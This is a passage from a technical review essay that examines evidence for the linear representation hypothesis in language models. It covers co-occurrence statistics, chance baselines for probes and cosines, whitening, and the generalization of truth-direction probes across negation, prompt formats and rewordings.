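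The tests on LLaMA-2 used the same 27 concepts as the 2023 study by Park and colleagues. The difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned with the matching differences between words, as the theory predicts. This adds evidence about how contexts relate to words, but it doesn't broaden the sample of concepts.

### Where hierarchies get their right angles

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the statistical account to categories. It starts from the observation that the closer two nouns are in WordNet, the more their co-occurrence in Wikipedia exceeds what their frequencies predict. On the fitted curve, this excess is 1.967 for a word with itself and shrinks by 71% with each step along the tree.

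A small example shows what such a curve does. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, through "plant", and the curve gives them 0.166. "Flower" and "bird" are four steps apart, through "organism", and get 0.014. If we build vectors for "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" whose inner products are these numbers, the variation along the direction that separates plants from animals is

1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105

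The value along the direction that separates "flower" from "tree" is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broad distinction is therefore stronger than the finer ones. We don't need to assume that a model organizes concepts into a tree for some purpose.

The study tested this order on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. It sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting category, and compared the main directions among Gemma's vectors with the predicted ones. The two sets of directions agreed much better than when the vectors were shuffled among the words. Artificial vectors built from the curve alone also reproduced the nearly 90-degree angle that Park and colleagues reported in 2024 between a parent category's vector and the step from it to its child's vector.

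The right angle is real, since it disappears when the parents are shuffled, but it's weak evidence that the model arranges its concepts so that one can change without affecting another. The match with co-occurrence statistics doesn't prove that Gemma acquired its geometry from them either, because a model trained to do something more sophisticated would also have to reproduce them.

Selection limits this test too. The words had to be single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and have one clear meaning. That left 11,735 words, and only 21 starting categories had enough of them to form the 15-word trees. More importantly for studies of activations, the agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, though still better than chance. The researchers tested those layers with single words, such as "Animal", so the weaker result may partly reflect the lack of context.

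### Changing the data instead of counting it

Experiments that train models on altered text can test causes, which counting cannot. Besides the deletion test by Korchinski and colleagues, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) alters co-occurrence statistics, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trains language models on text with scrambled numbers, and *Rewriting History* (2025) edits the batches a model trains on. Biderman and colleagues retrained some of their Pythia models, which have public data and a known training order, on text with altered pronouns.

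| Study | Change to the data | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korchinski and colleagues | Deleted the co-occurrences of the tested pairs | Analogies between word vectors | Accuracy barely fell |
| *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* | Heavily perturbed the co-occurrence statistics | Curved shapes formed by word vectors | The shapes survived |
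| *Convergent Evolution* | Removed different kinds of co-occurrence involving numbers | Geometry of number tokens in language models | Repeating patterns survived; shared geometry weakened gradually |
| *Rewriting History* | Removed subject–object co-occurrences from training batches | Factual accuracy of language models | Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above always giving the commonest answer |
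| Biderman and colleagues | Made masculine pronouns feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training | Gender bias on two benchmarks | Bias fell |

None of these experiments changes how often a language model sees a concept's words and then measures whether the differences between them become more or less parallel. *Convergent Evolution* comes closest. Language models tend to represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* replaced the numbers at random, keeping only how often each one occurs. The patterns still appeared, because the frequencies of numbers in text have the same periods. A regularity that looks like knowledge of arithmetic can therefore come from frequency alone. The finer geometry, however, did depend on which words and numbers appear together.

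*Rewriting History* supports the claim that co-occurrence helps cause models to learn facts, but not that it is the only cause. Removing every occurrence of the terms, rather than only their co-occurrences, stopped the learning completely. But that changes the data much more, so it doesn't show which of the removed sentences mattered.

The retraining experiment by Biderman and colleagues would be easy to adapt. It changed the largest of their four models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring anti-stereotyped ones on one benchmark. Researchers could compute the gender direction before and after retraining to see whether the model's representation of gender changed as well as its output.

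### Familiar lists and memorized passages

BATS has been public since 2016, and WordNet for much longer. Wikipedia and C4 are often used as training data. Meta and Google haven't released the training sets for LLaMA-2 and Gemma, so outsiders can't search them for the stimuli used in these studies.

Contamination probably matters little for lists of common word pairs. A copy of BATS in the training data would put "follow" next to "follows" a few more times, but ordinary text already contains both words in an enormous number of sentences. And if deleting all the direct co-occurrences of a category's pairs hardly changes the analogies between word vectors, adding a few shouldn't change them much. Contamination could matter more for rare pairs, since a few copies of a list could double the count for a pair that co-occurs only 19 times.

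Texts are a bigger worry, especially with a prediction filter. A model that has memorized a passage will usually predict its next word with great confidence. Suppose it has memorized 1% of the contexts in a sample of web text, and 95% of those pass the filter, compared with 5% of the rest. Memorized contexts then make up

0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 16%

of the filtered set. In such a context the model may output "walked" because it has seen that exact sentence many times, not because it has worked out that the past tense fits. At the last layer the embedding still has to give "walked" a high score, so a probe counts the context as a success either way.

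The filter that Park and colleagues used in 2026 helps exclude memorized passages because it requires the three most probable next tokens to be verbs of the same form. After a memorized passage, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and the second and third most probable tokens may not be verbs of that form. Nobody has reported what share of the contexts that passed the filter were memorized.

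Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't help here, because it withholds the test items only from the probe. The language model may already have seen them in its own training. Sakata and colleagues fitted their maps on some continents and tested them on others, which is a strict test of the map, but the model's training text covered all of them. This overlap is unavoidable for facts, because a model can only recall what it has learned.

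Several kinds of material could separate memory from a general pattern:

- Text written after the model's training ended can't be a memorized passage, although it will still contain stock phrases and quotations.
- Invented words and entities have no history in the data. But an invented word is normally split into several tokens and so has no unembedding vector of its own, which limits the test to activations. An invented country also has no capital for the model to recall unless the prompt supplies one.
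- Models with open training data allow a direct search. The tool that Merullo and colleagues built for OLMo records the exact position of each term, so researchers could use it to check whether a stimulus appeared in training and how often.

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia models of eight sizes, each on two versions of the Pile, a collection of text: the original and a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. If linear structure depended heavily on repeated passages, it should be weaker in the models trained on the second version. The comparison is imperfect because removing duplicates shrank the data from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, and they trained on the smaller set about one and a half times to compensate. They also used the models to study memorization, and found that a passage's position in the training order makes little difference to whether the model memorizes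 it.

None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of memorization on linear structure. The argument that contamination is a serious problem therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, and nobody can yet quantify the effect.

### Real, but only for common material?

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could accept all the evidence on frequency and still keep nearly all of the hypothesis. Models learn everything from data, so we should expect them to represent well-documented concepts more cleanly. If 1,000 co-occurrences produce a direction that reliably changes the model's output, the direction is real, wherever it came from. On this view, the frequency results only help predict which concepts will have linear structure.

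I think the first half of this reply is right. Frequency changes the model itself, so it is not an artefact in the way that sorting texts by the model's prediction is, which changes only the measurement. Whether the second half is right depends on the evaluation distribution. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that follows this law exactly, the top 10,000 make up 81% of running text. A claim about typical web text could therefore exclude nine tenths of the vocabulary and still cover most of the text the model processes. The same exclusion would invalidate a claim about all words, and it matters for facts about people, companies and stars, which are mostly rare.

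It's also unclear whether linear structure is absent from rare material or only harder to see. If rare words have noisier vectors, as Ethayarajh and colleagues found for word2vec, the differences between them will look less parallel even when each contains the concept's direction. A direction computed from common pairs might then work on rare ones, and linear structure would be less limited than the cosines suggest. The small comparison by Rohweder and colleagues fits either explanation, since their map for capitals got five of 13 rarer countries right.

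More training data might move the limit. If OLMo-7B's threshold stayed at 1,000, stars and their constellations would reach it with about 48 times as much text of the same kind. But Merullo and colleagues found a different threshold in each of their three models, which differ in size and training data, so there is no reason to assume that any of these thresholds is constant.

A correctness filter also doesn't limit a study to the frequent facts for which linear maps work best. Most of the constellation facts would pass the filter for OLMo-7B, even though the linear map for that relation is poor. To limit a claim to frequent material, researchers have to count how often the material appears in the training data, which is possible only for models whose training data is open or well approximated by a public corpus.

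## How much linear structure appears when there is no concept to find?

Some tests find linear structure in random numbers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any two small groups of points, and almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. A result from a stimulus set therefore supports a claim about a concept only if it is stronger than what the same test gives when the labels or the vectors have nothing to do with that concept.

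### Separating a few hundred points

The boundary of a linear probe is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Thomas Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted how many ways of labelling N points such a boundary can reproduce. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the number in d dimensions is

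2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), for k from 0 to d

Three points in a plane have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce all of them. The corners of a square have 16, and a line can produce 14, all but the two that pair opposite corners.

If N points are in general position and N is at most d + 1, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of them. The probe has d weights and an offset, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Requiring an output of exactly +1 or −1 for each point gives N linear equations, and these can always be solved because there are no more equations than unknowns.

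LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 stimuli if their vectors are in general position. The 2023 study by Park and colleagues used 432 French and Spanish passages. These can be divided into two groups in about 10^130 ways, and under the same condition a hyperplane can separate the groups in every case, including a division by coin toss. At 8,000 points, a hyperplane can still produce 98% of all labellings. The share falls to one half at 8,194 points and to 1% by 8,400.

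Perfect accuracy on the stimuli used to fit a probe is therefore no evidence of a concept. But Park and colleagues didn't fit a probe to their passages. They took the French-to-Spanish direction from 35 word pairs, so Cover's result can't explain why that direction separates the passages.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues about similarity measures that are unaffected by invertible linear transformations. Such a measure generally gives the same score to any two models whose vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

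### Shuffling the labels

Even a plain difference of means can separate noise. Suppose you have 432 vectors of independent random numbers, label half of them "French" at random, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Each vector tends to lie closer to its own group's average because it was included in that average. The share of vectors on the correct side of the midpoint is about Φ(√(d/N)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of vectors. For d = 4,096 and N = 432, that is 99.9%. A histogram of the projections onto this difference would show two clean clusters, but new random vectors would fall on the correct side only half the time.

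The vectors in the 2024 WordNet study have a stronger version of this property. Park and colleagues scale each category's vector so that the words used to fit it score exactly 1 on average, whatever those words are, which means that only the scores of held-out words are informative.

Held-out accuracy also has a chance level, which can rise above 50% when researchers report only the best of several layers. On 100 held-out stimuli, random labels give 50% on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If researchers tried all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 and the layers were independent, the best would reach about 60% by luck alone. The layers are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but no simple formula gives it.

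Researchers can solve this by shuffling the labels among the stimuli, repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, and recording the best accuracy. After 1,000 repetitions, they know how often shuffled labels do as well as the real ones. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 test of this kind by Guo and colleagues, who found that embeddings align with attributes such as gender, age and occupation more strongly than under random pairings. Lee and colleagues also warn that such a test can only reject one particular model of randomness and does not show that the representation is linear.

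Shuffling labels among sentences is too lenient a control when the same words recur across them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each *word* a random label and keeping it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might be in class 7 in every sentence. The test sentences are new but contain familiar words, so a probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found that popular probes for parts of speech had low selectivity. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but substantially less selective.

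A control task would suit the 2026 study of verb forms by Park and colleagues, which splits its data by context rather than by verb. For each of the roughly 300 verb pairs, a coin toss would decide which form counts as the "base" form, and the filter would be rerun with the new groups. Gemma-3-4B's vectors have 2,560 dimensions, far more than the roughly 600 tokens, so some direction separates the two groups whatever the results of the coin tosses. If a probe for the coin-toss groups did nearly as well as the probe for tense, the tense probe's accuracy would come mostly from memorizing individual verbs.

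### The angle between unrelated directions

The usual measure of how far two concept directions agree is their cosine. To find its chance level, take two random directions in d dimensions and rotate the space until the first points along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For large d it is nearly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

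expected |cosine| ≈ √(2/(πd))

For LLaMA-2, the expected absolute cosine similarity between two random directions is 0.012, and about 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle. Gemma-2B, the model in the WordNet study, has 2,048 dimensions, and the expected value is 0.018.

Near-right angles arise so easily by chance that finding one between two concepts reveals little about either. They can still be useful to a model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses nearly orthogonal random vectors to prove that a model could store exponentially many features as linear directions.

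The formula assumes that vectors spread equally in all directions, which raw unembedding vectors may not do. If most of their variation lay in about 100 dimensions, the expected absolute cosine would be 0.08, whatever the nominal d. For raw vectors, measuring the cosines of random pairs is safer than relying on the formula.

### What the causal inner product does

Training doesn't determine the angles between a model's vectors. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and compensating in the context embeddings, can change the angles while leaving all the output probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, which they call causal, that puts the vectors for two concepts at right angles if the concepts can vary independently. They call such concepts causally separable. English-to-French is separable from gender, since "king", "queen", "roi"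 and "reine" cover all four combinations, but it isn't separable from English-to-Russian.

To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. Under that assumption, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors narrows down the choice without settling it. They take the simplest remaining option, and say that they have no principle for preferring it:

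⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

This formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary inner products. Whitening rescales the space so that the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction. Suppose the words have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and two unrelated differences are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.98 because the first axis dominates both. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

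Whitening can therefore remove a false similarity, but it also pushes unrelated vectors toward a right angle whether or not they represent concepts. Golechha and colleagues point out that the definition would also be satisfied by an inner product that put every pair of different vectors at a right angle. So right angles between separable concepts can't be the main evidence for this inner product. It would be better evidence if concepts with related meanings did not end up near a right angle.

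There are practical arguments for and against whitening. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a paper on code search, warns that whitening amplifies noise in directions where the data hardly vary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few features, and reports that unembedding vectors gave no meaningful features without whitening. In the WordNet study, the right angles between parent and child categories also disappear if one centres the vectors but doesn't whiten them.

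### Toasters, penguins and submarines

Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots tested the WordNet study's claims on made-up concepts in a 2024 blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. In 2025, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues published a longer version with more experiments and some theory, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code with the same settings on two word lists from ChatGPT. One list groups emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other has five nonsense categories of roughly 100 objects each. "Random 1", for example, contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

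The nonsense categories gave much the same pictures as the animals. Words for joy were centred near zero along the sadness direction, although the critics had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. The critics also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and found the same right angles and shapes. They concluded that the results follow from whitening and high dimension and don't reveal anything about what the model learned.

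Their theoretical argument starts with a six-letter vocabulary in six dimensions, where whitening makes the letters' vectors a, b, c, d, e and f mutually orthogonal. Call the first three letters "bleggs", and call the letter a on its own a "lant". These categories are meaningless, but with the mean as the vector for "blegg",

blegg · (lant − blegg) = (a + b + c)/3 · a − |(a + b + c)/3|² = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

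This is the right angle the theory predicts between a parent category and the step to its child. (The post uses the sum a + b + c instead of the mean, which gives −2 rather than 0, but the scaling in the WordNet study requires the mean, so the argument still holds.) Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the critics expect the relation to hold only up to errors of about 1/√d.

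The other claim they attack is about polytopes. The WordNet study represents a set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the shape whose corners are their vectors. Three categories give a triangle, and four give a tetrahedron. But any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got such shapes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. So although getting the shape is trivial, its size may reflect how much the words in a category have in common.

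### The reply and the new baselines

In a reply under the first post, one of the WordNet study's authors agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines but disputed the result for emotions. The critics had plotted words for joy without computing a vector for joy. When the author computed vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above chance. The two vectors are therefore not orthogonal, though they are positively related, as one might expect of two kinds of emotion.

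The figures in the reply suggest that one can steer both ways even if opposites don't point in opposite directions, which the critics worried was impossible. The step from joy to sadness has a cosine of 0.68 with the sadness vector, which implies a cosine of about −0.56 with the joy vector, so adding that step should raise sadness and lower joy. The sadness vector alone instead contrasts sadness with the rest of the vocabulary, most of which isn't about emotions.

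The published version of the WordNet study adds two baselines for the right angle between a parent and the step to its child. One replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moves far from 0. Park and colleagues read this as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angle. Lee and colleagues call the contrast largely trivial, and the algebra supports them. If child c and random parent p are unrelated and equally long, then

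cos(c − p, p) ≈ −|p|² / (√2 |p| · |p|) = −0.71

because c − p contains −p. Any unrelated vectors would produce this contrast.

In the shuffled baseline, the other one, overlapping word lists were enough to create the right angle, as they are for "blegg" and "lant". When each category used a separate 70% of the words, the real vectors stayed near 0 and the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2, which Park and colleagues call highly nontrivial in a space of this size.

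But random vectors should give a cosine of about −0.2 here. A parent's mean includes noise from the particular words in its sample, which makes its vector longer, and only 70% of the child's sampled words contribute to that noise. For means of random vectors, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half as many words as its parent and −0.16 if it has a quarter as many. This doesn't happen with real vectors because the words in a real category share a component that averaging doesn't remove, as the held-out words had already shown.

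Arithmetic also helps explain why the cosines for the real vectors are near 0. If the children divide up all of a parent's words, the parent's mean is the weighted average of the children's means. The steps from the parent to its children must then average to zero, so they can't all point the same way along the parent's vector. Individual children could still deviate if, for example, mammals scored as more "animal" than insects. Park and colleagues report cosines close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, which rules out large deviations of this kind. However, they look for a direction along which all of a category's words score alike, which favours this outcome.

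The steering results in the WordNet study also need a shuffled baseline. Adding a plant-to-animal vector of length 1 raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But Park and colleagues tested the vector on the same words they had used to compute it. With two lists of 200 random vectors each, a difference of means would give a change of about 4.5. The reptile–mammal changes averaged −0.06 but had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, compared with 1.4 for arbitrary pairs of words in the whitened space. Steering toward animals therefore moves the log-odds of individual reptile–mammal pairs almost as much as it would for any two words.

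### Which results beat chance?

| Result | With random vectors | With the model's vectors | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category's held-out words score as members | Near 0 | Near 1 | Yes |
| Sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors | Near 0 | Clearly positive | Yes |
| Separable concepts are nearly orthogonal | Average absolute cosine 0.012 | Near 0 | No |
| Categories form triangles and tetrahedra | Practically always | Yes | No |
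| Parent is orthogonal to the step to its child, complete lists | Near 0 | Near 0 | No |
| The same, with a separate 70% of words for each category | About −0.2 | Near 0 | Yes, but mainly because category members share a component |

The similarity between sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, is the best evidence that the vectors reflect a hierarchy. The word lists for mammals and birds have almost no words in common, so overlap can't produce the similarity, and it vanished when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. The similarity doesn't show that the model uses a hierarchy, because word statistics alone could produce this geometry, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues.

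Chance orthogonality doesn't explain the pattern among the 27 concepts of the 2023 study either. Park and colleagues computed the absolute cosine for each of the 351 pairs of concepts. If all the directions were random, the largest value would typically be about 0.05. The grid of results has clear blocks of higher values, one for the ten concepts that involve verbs and one for the four pairs of languages. The causal inner product made the language block clearer. In LLaMA-2, English-to-French had a low ordinary cosine with the other language directions, but a high causal cosine with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish. In Gemma-2B, only the causal cosines reflected meaning.

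However, some of this pattern may come from overlap between the concepts. If English, French, German and Spanish had unrelated random vectors e, f, g and s, the directions f − e and g − f would have a cosine of about −0.5, because both contain f with opposite signs. The directions f − e and s − g share no vector, so their cosine would be about 0. Park and colleagues found that English-to-French was nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish, as would be expected from random vectors even if no two languages were more alike than any others.

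The model assumes that French has the same vector in every list. This could hold because French words share a component, which would be a finding about LLaMA-2, or because the lists reuse the same French words. The verb concepts raise the same question, since seven of the ten start from the base form of a verb and at least some verbs, such as "accept" and "add", appear in several lists. With random vectors, two lists of 30 pairs sharing 20 base verbs would give directions with a cosine of 0.33.

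Researchers could settle this by shuffling the vectors among the words and computing the grid again, since any block that remained would come from reused words. They could also give each concept its own verbs. Reused words are less likely to explain the overlap between capitalization and most of the language directions, because that overlap is missing for French and Spanish, whose capitalization rules are similar.

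## Do the directions survive new wording, new topics and new datasets?

A probe can beat every chance baseline by detecting something other than the concept, such as the length, source, topic or layout of the texts, if these differ between groups. To find out which of these features a probe relies on, researchers have to test it on stimuli where the feature no longer correlates with the label.

### What a random split preserves

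Suppose half the texts in a set express a concept and half don't, and half have one format and half another. Let ρ be the correlation between concept and format. A probe that reads only the format is right for a share

(1 + ρ) / 2

of the texts. With ρ = 0.9, that is 95%. If the researchers set aside a random fifth of the texts for testing, that fifth has the same correlation apart from sampling noise, so the probe gets about 95% again. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't help. Control tasks don't help either, because they detect memorized words. On a new set where format and concept are unrelated, the probe falls to 50%, and where the correlation is −0.9, it falls to 5%.

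A score far below chance therefore means that the probe found a real signal whose relation to the label has reversed.

### Perfect scores for types of reasoning

In the extreme case, each class of texts comes from its own source, so ρ is 1. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a set in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, because studies of reasoning often have this design. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations). At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, an open model, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation.

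But the questions also differ in format. αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. LogiQA questions include a passage to reason about, while an ARC prompt may contain only the question. A probe for the source dataset was also 100% accurate, and it had to be, because each reasoning type came from its own dataset and so the two probes had equivalent labels.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the response length, and kept only what the regression could not predict. On these residuals, the probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

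That conclusion is too strong. Regressing out the dataset means subtracting each dataset's average from its own activations. The three groups then have nearly the same mean, so a linear probe has nothing to use. Because each label corresponds to one dataset, this step would reduce accuracy to chance even if Qwen had a genuine direction for deduction. It would also erase the difference between French and English if all the French sentences came from one file and all the English ones from another. The authors concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and leave the obvious alternative, controlling only for option count and response length, to future work.

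Their other checks are only partly conclusive. Without αNLI, every question has four options and accuracy stays near-perfect, so the probe doesn't need the option count. They report that option count alone predicts the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy, but answering "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four gets 500 of the 750 questions right, or 67%.

The experiment shows that perfect accuracy in this design is not evidence of separate representations for types of reasoning. It is unknown how much of that accuracy would remain after controlling for format alone. To find out, researchers would need either one benchmark that contains several types of reasoning, or at least two datasets per type so that they can fit the probe on one dataset of each type and test it on the other.

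### Templates for truth

Researchers have varied the stimuli most thoroughly for truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of true and false statements for LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each basic set fills in one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Other sets negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were very likely to understand, which separates how a model represents truth from its factual knowledge. As they acknowledge, this also means the sets can't distinguish truth from common belief.

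Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and in the larger models the true statements separated clearly from the false ones. The templates help to explain this clarity, because they kept the datasets from varying much in anything but truth. When sentence structure and topic are fixed, truth is likely to be among the largest remaining differences, provided the model represents it at all. The plots are good evidence that the larger models do represent truth, but they don't show that it is an equally prominent feature of ordinary text.

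The main rival explanation is that the directions track plausibility rather than truth, since a language model is trained to tell likely text from unlikely text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement and its log probability correlated at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark built a set of nonfactual texts that end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this set did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on sets where likely statements tend to be false. So the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

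The most striking transfer result came from probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("larger" and "smaller"), which were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. This is impressive because the two topics have almost nothing in common. But a plausibility probe also succeeds on the Spanish set, which limits what this result can prove. Negated statements make a harder test.

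### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's earlier method, which trains small neural networks rather than linear probes to recognize true statements, on negated statements. They rebuilt the probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Probes trained on other topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"). For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%.

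These probes had passed a test on an unseen topic before they failed. But the statements on every topic were affirmative, so a probe could succeed by detecting what Marks and Tegmark call close association. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and a statement that links them is usually true if affirmative and false if it contains "not".

Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%. But the training data also contained about 16,000 affirmative statements, so the negated ones made up roughly 3% and could do little to offset the association. Marks and Tegmark trained on city statements together with their negations. In a balanced set like this, close association goes with truth in the affirmative half and with falsehood in the negated half, so it cancels out in a difference of means. Their probes generalized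 better, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. The method removes only the correlates that reverse under negation, so it does not remove being commonly believed, which goes with truth in both halves.

Later studies examine whether the problem lies in the probes or in the models. Most measure AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every true statement scores below every false one.

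In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the counts show on how many topics the direction did not reverse, not how well it worked.

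Whether a truth direction survives negation also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were near-perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explains about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse explains about 10%. The two are about equal at layer 12, and the second dominates in later layers.

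Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace containing both directions. They examined layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues describe as a transitional stage. Bao and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so the model's failures on two topics may be due more to the choice of layer than to its abilities.

### Harder statements and different prompts

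A direction that works on negated statements can still fail when the model has to work out the answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and versions that list five cities. On the five-city statements, a probe trained on two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. Truth is therefore partly linearly readable in the five-city statements, but not along the direction that works for the two-city ones. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, so these experiments can't fully separate the effects of difficulty and length.

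Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact turned the direction almost perpendicular to the original. Yet probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred very well to simple facts with or without such a question (mean AUROC of 1.0 and 0.96). The truth of "37 + 15 = 52" and of "The city of Paris is in France" evidently share something that doesn't depend on topic or vocabulary.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 statements into dialogues in which an assistant states a truth or a falsehood. Probes trained on bare statements worked well when the dialogue ended with the statement but poorly when small talk followed it. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asks about truth and lies helped a great deal, and one about counting letters also helped, but less. Part of the failure therefore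 came from how the prompt ended, which is where the researchers took the activations.

They also centred the activations for each format and topic on their own average before applying the probe. They point out that a working lie detector can't do this because it sees one conversation at a time. Centring hides shifts in the probe's scores between formats and topics, and so does AUROC. Suppose a probe gives true statements a score of 2 and false ones a score of 0, and the threshold is 1. If every score rises by 5 in a new format, the AUROC is still a perfect 1.0, but the probe now classifies every statement as true.

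### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or machine translation into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on each altered version. If these probes also do badly, the problem isn't that a probe learned the wrong cue from the original wording.

On a set of simple statements, AUROCs were at least 0.96 with the original wording and fell as the altered text became less probable to the model. Translation also lowered them, even though it didn't make the text less probable. Some of the loss may come from damage to the facts, because a typo in a city's name can leave a word that doesn't name any city. Negation didn't lower the nonlinear probes' scores once their training data included negated statements. This supports the view that the information is present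 for both kinds of statement and that earlier probes failed because they relied on a cue that reverses under negation.

Haller and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping only questions that the model answers correctly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, the probes scored higher with this filter. But as the wording became stranger, their scores fell at nearly the same rate as without it. This kind of filter raises the starting score without selecting for representations that withstand rewording.

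### One truth direction or several?

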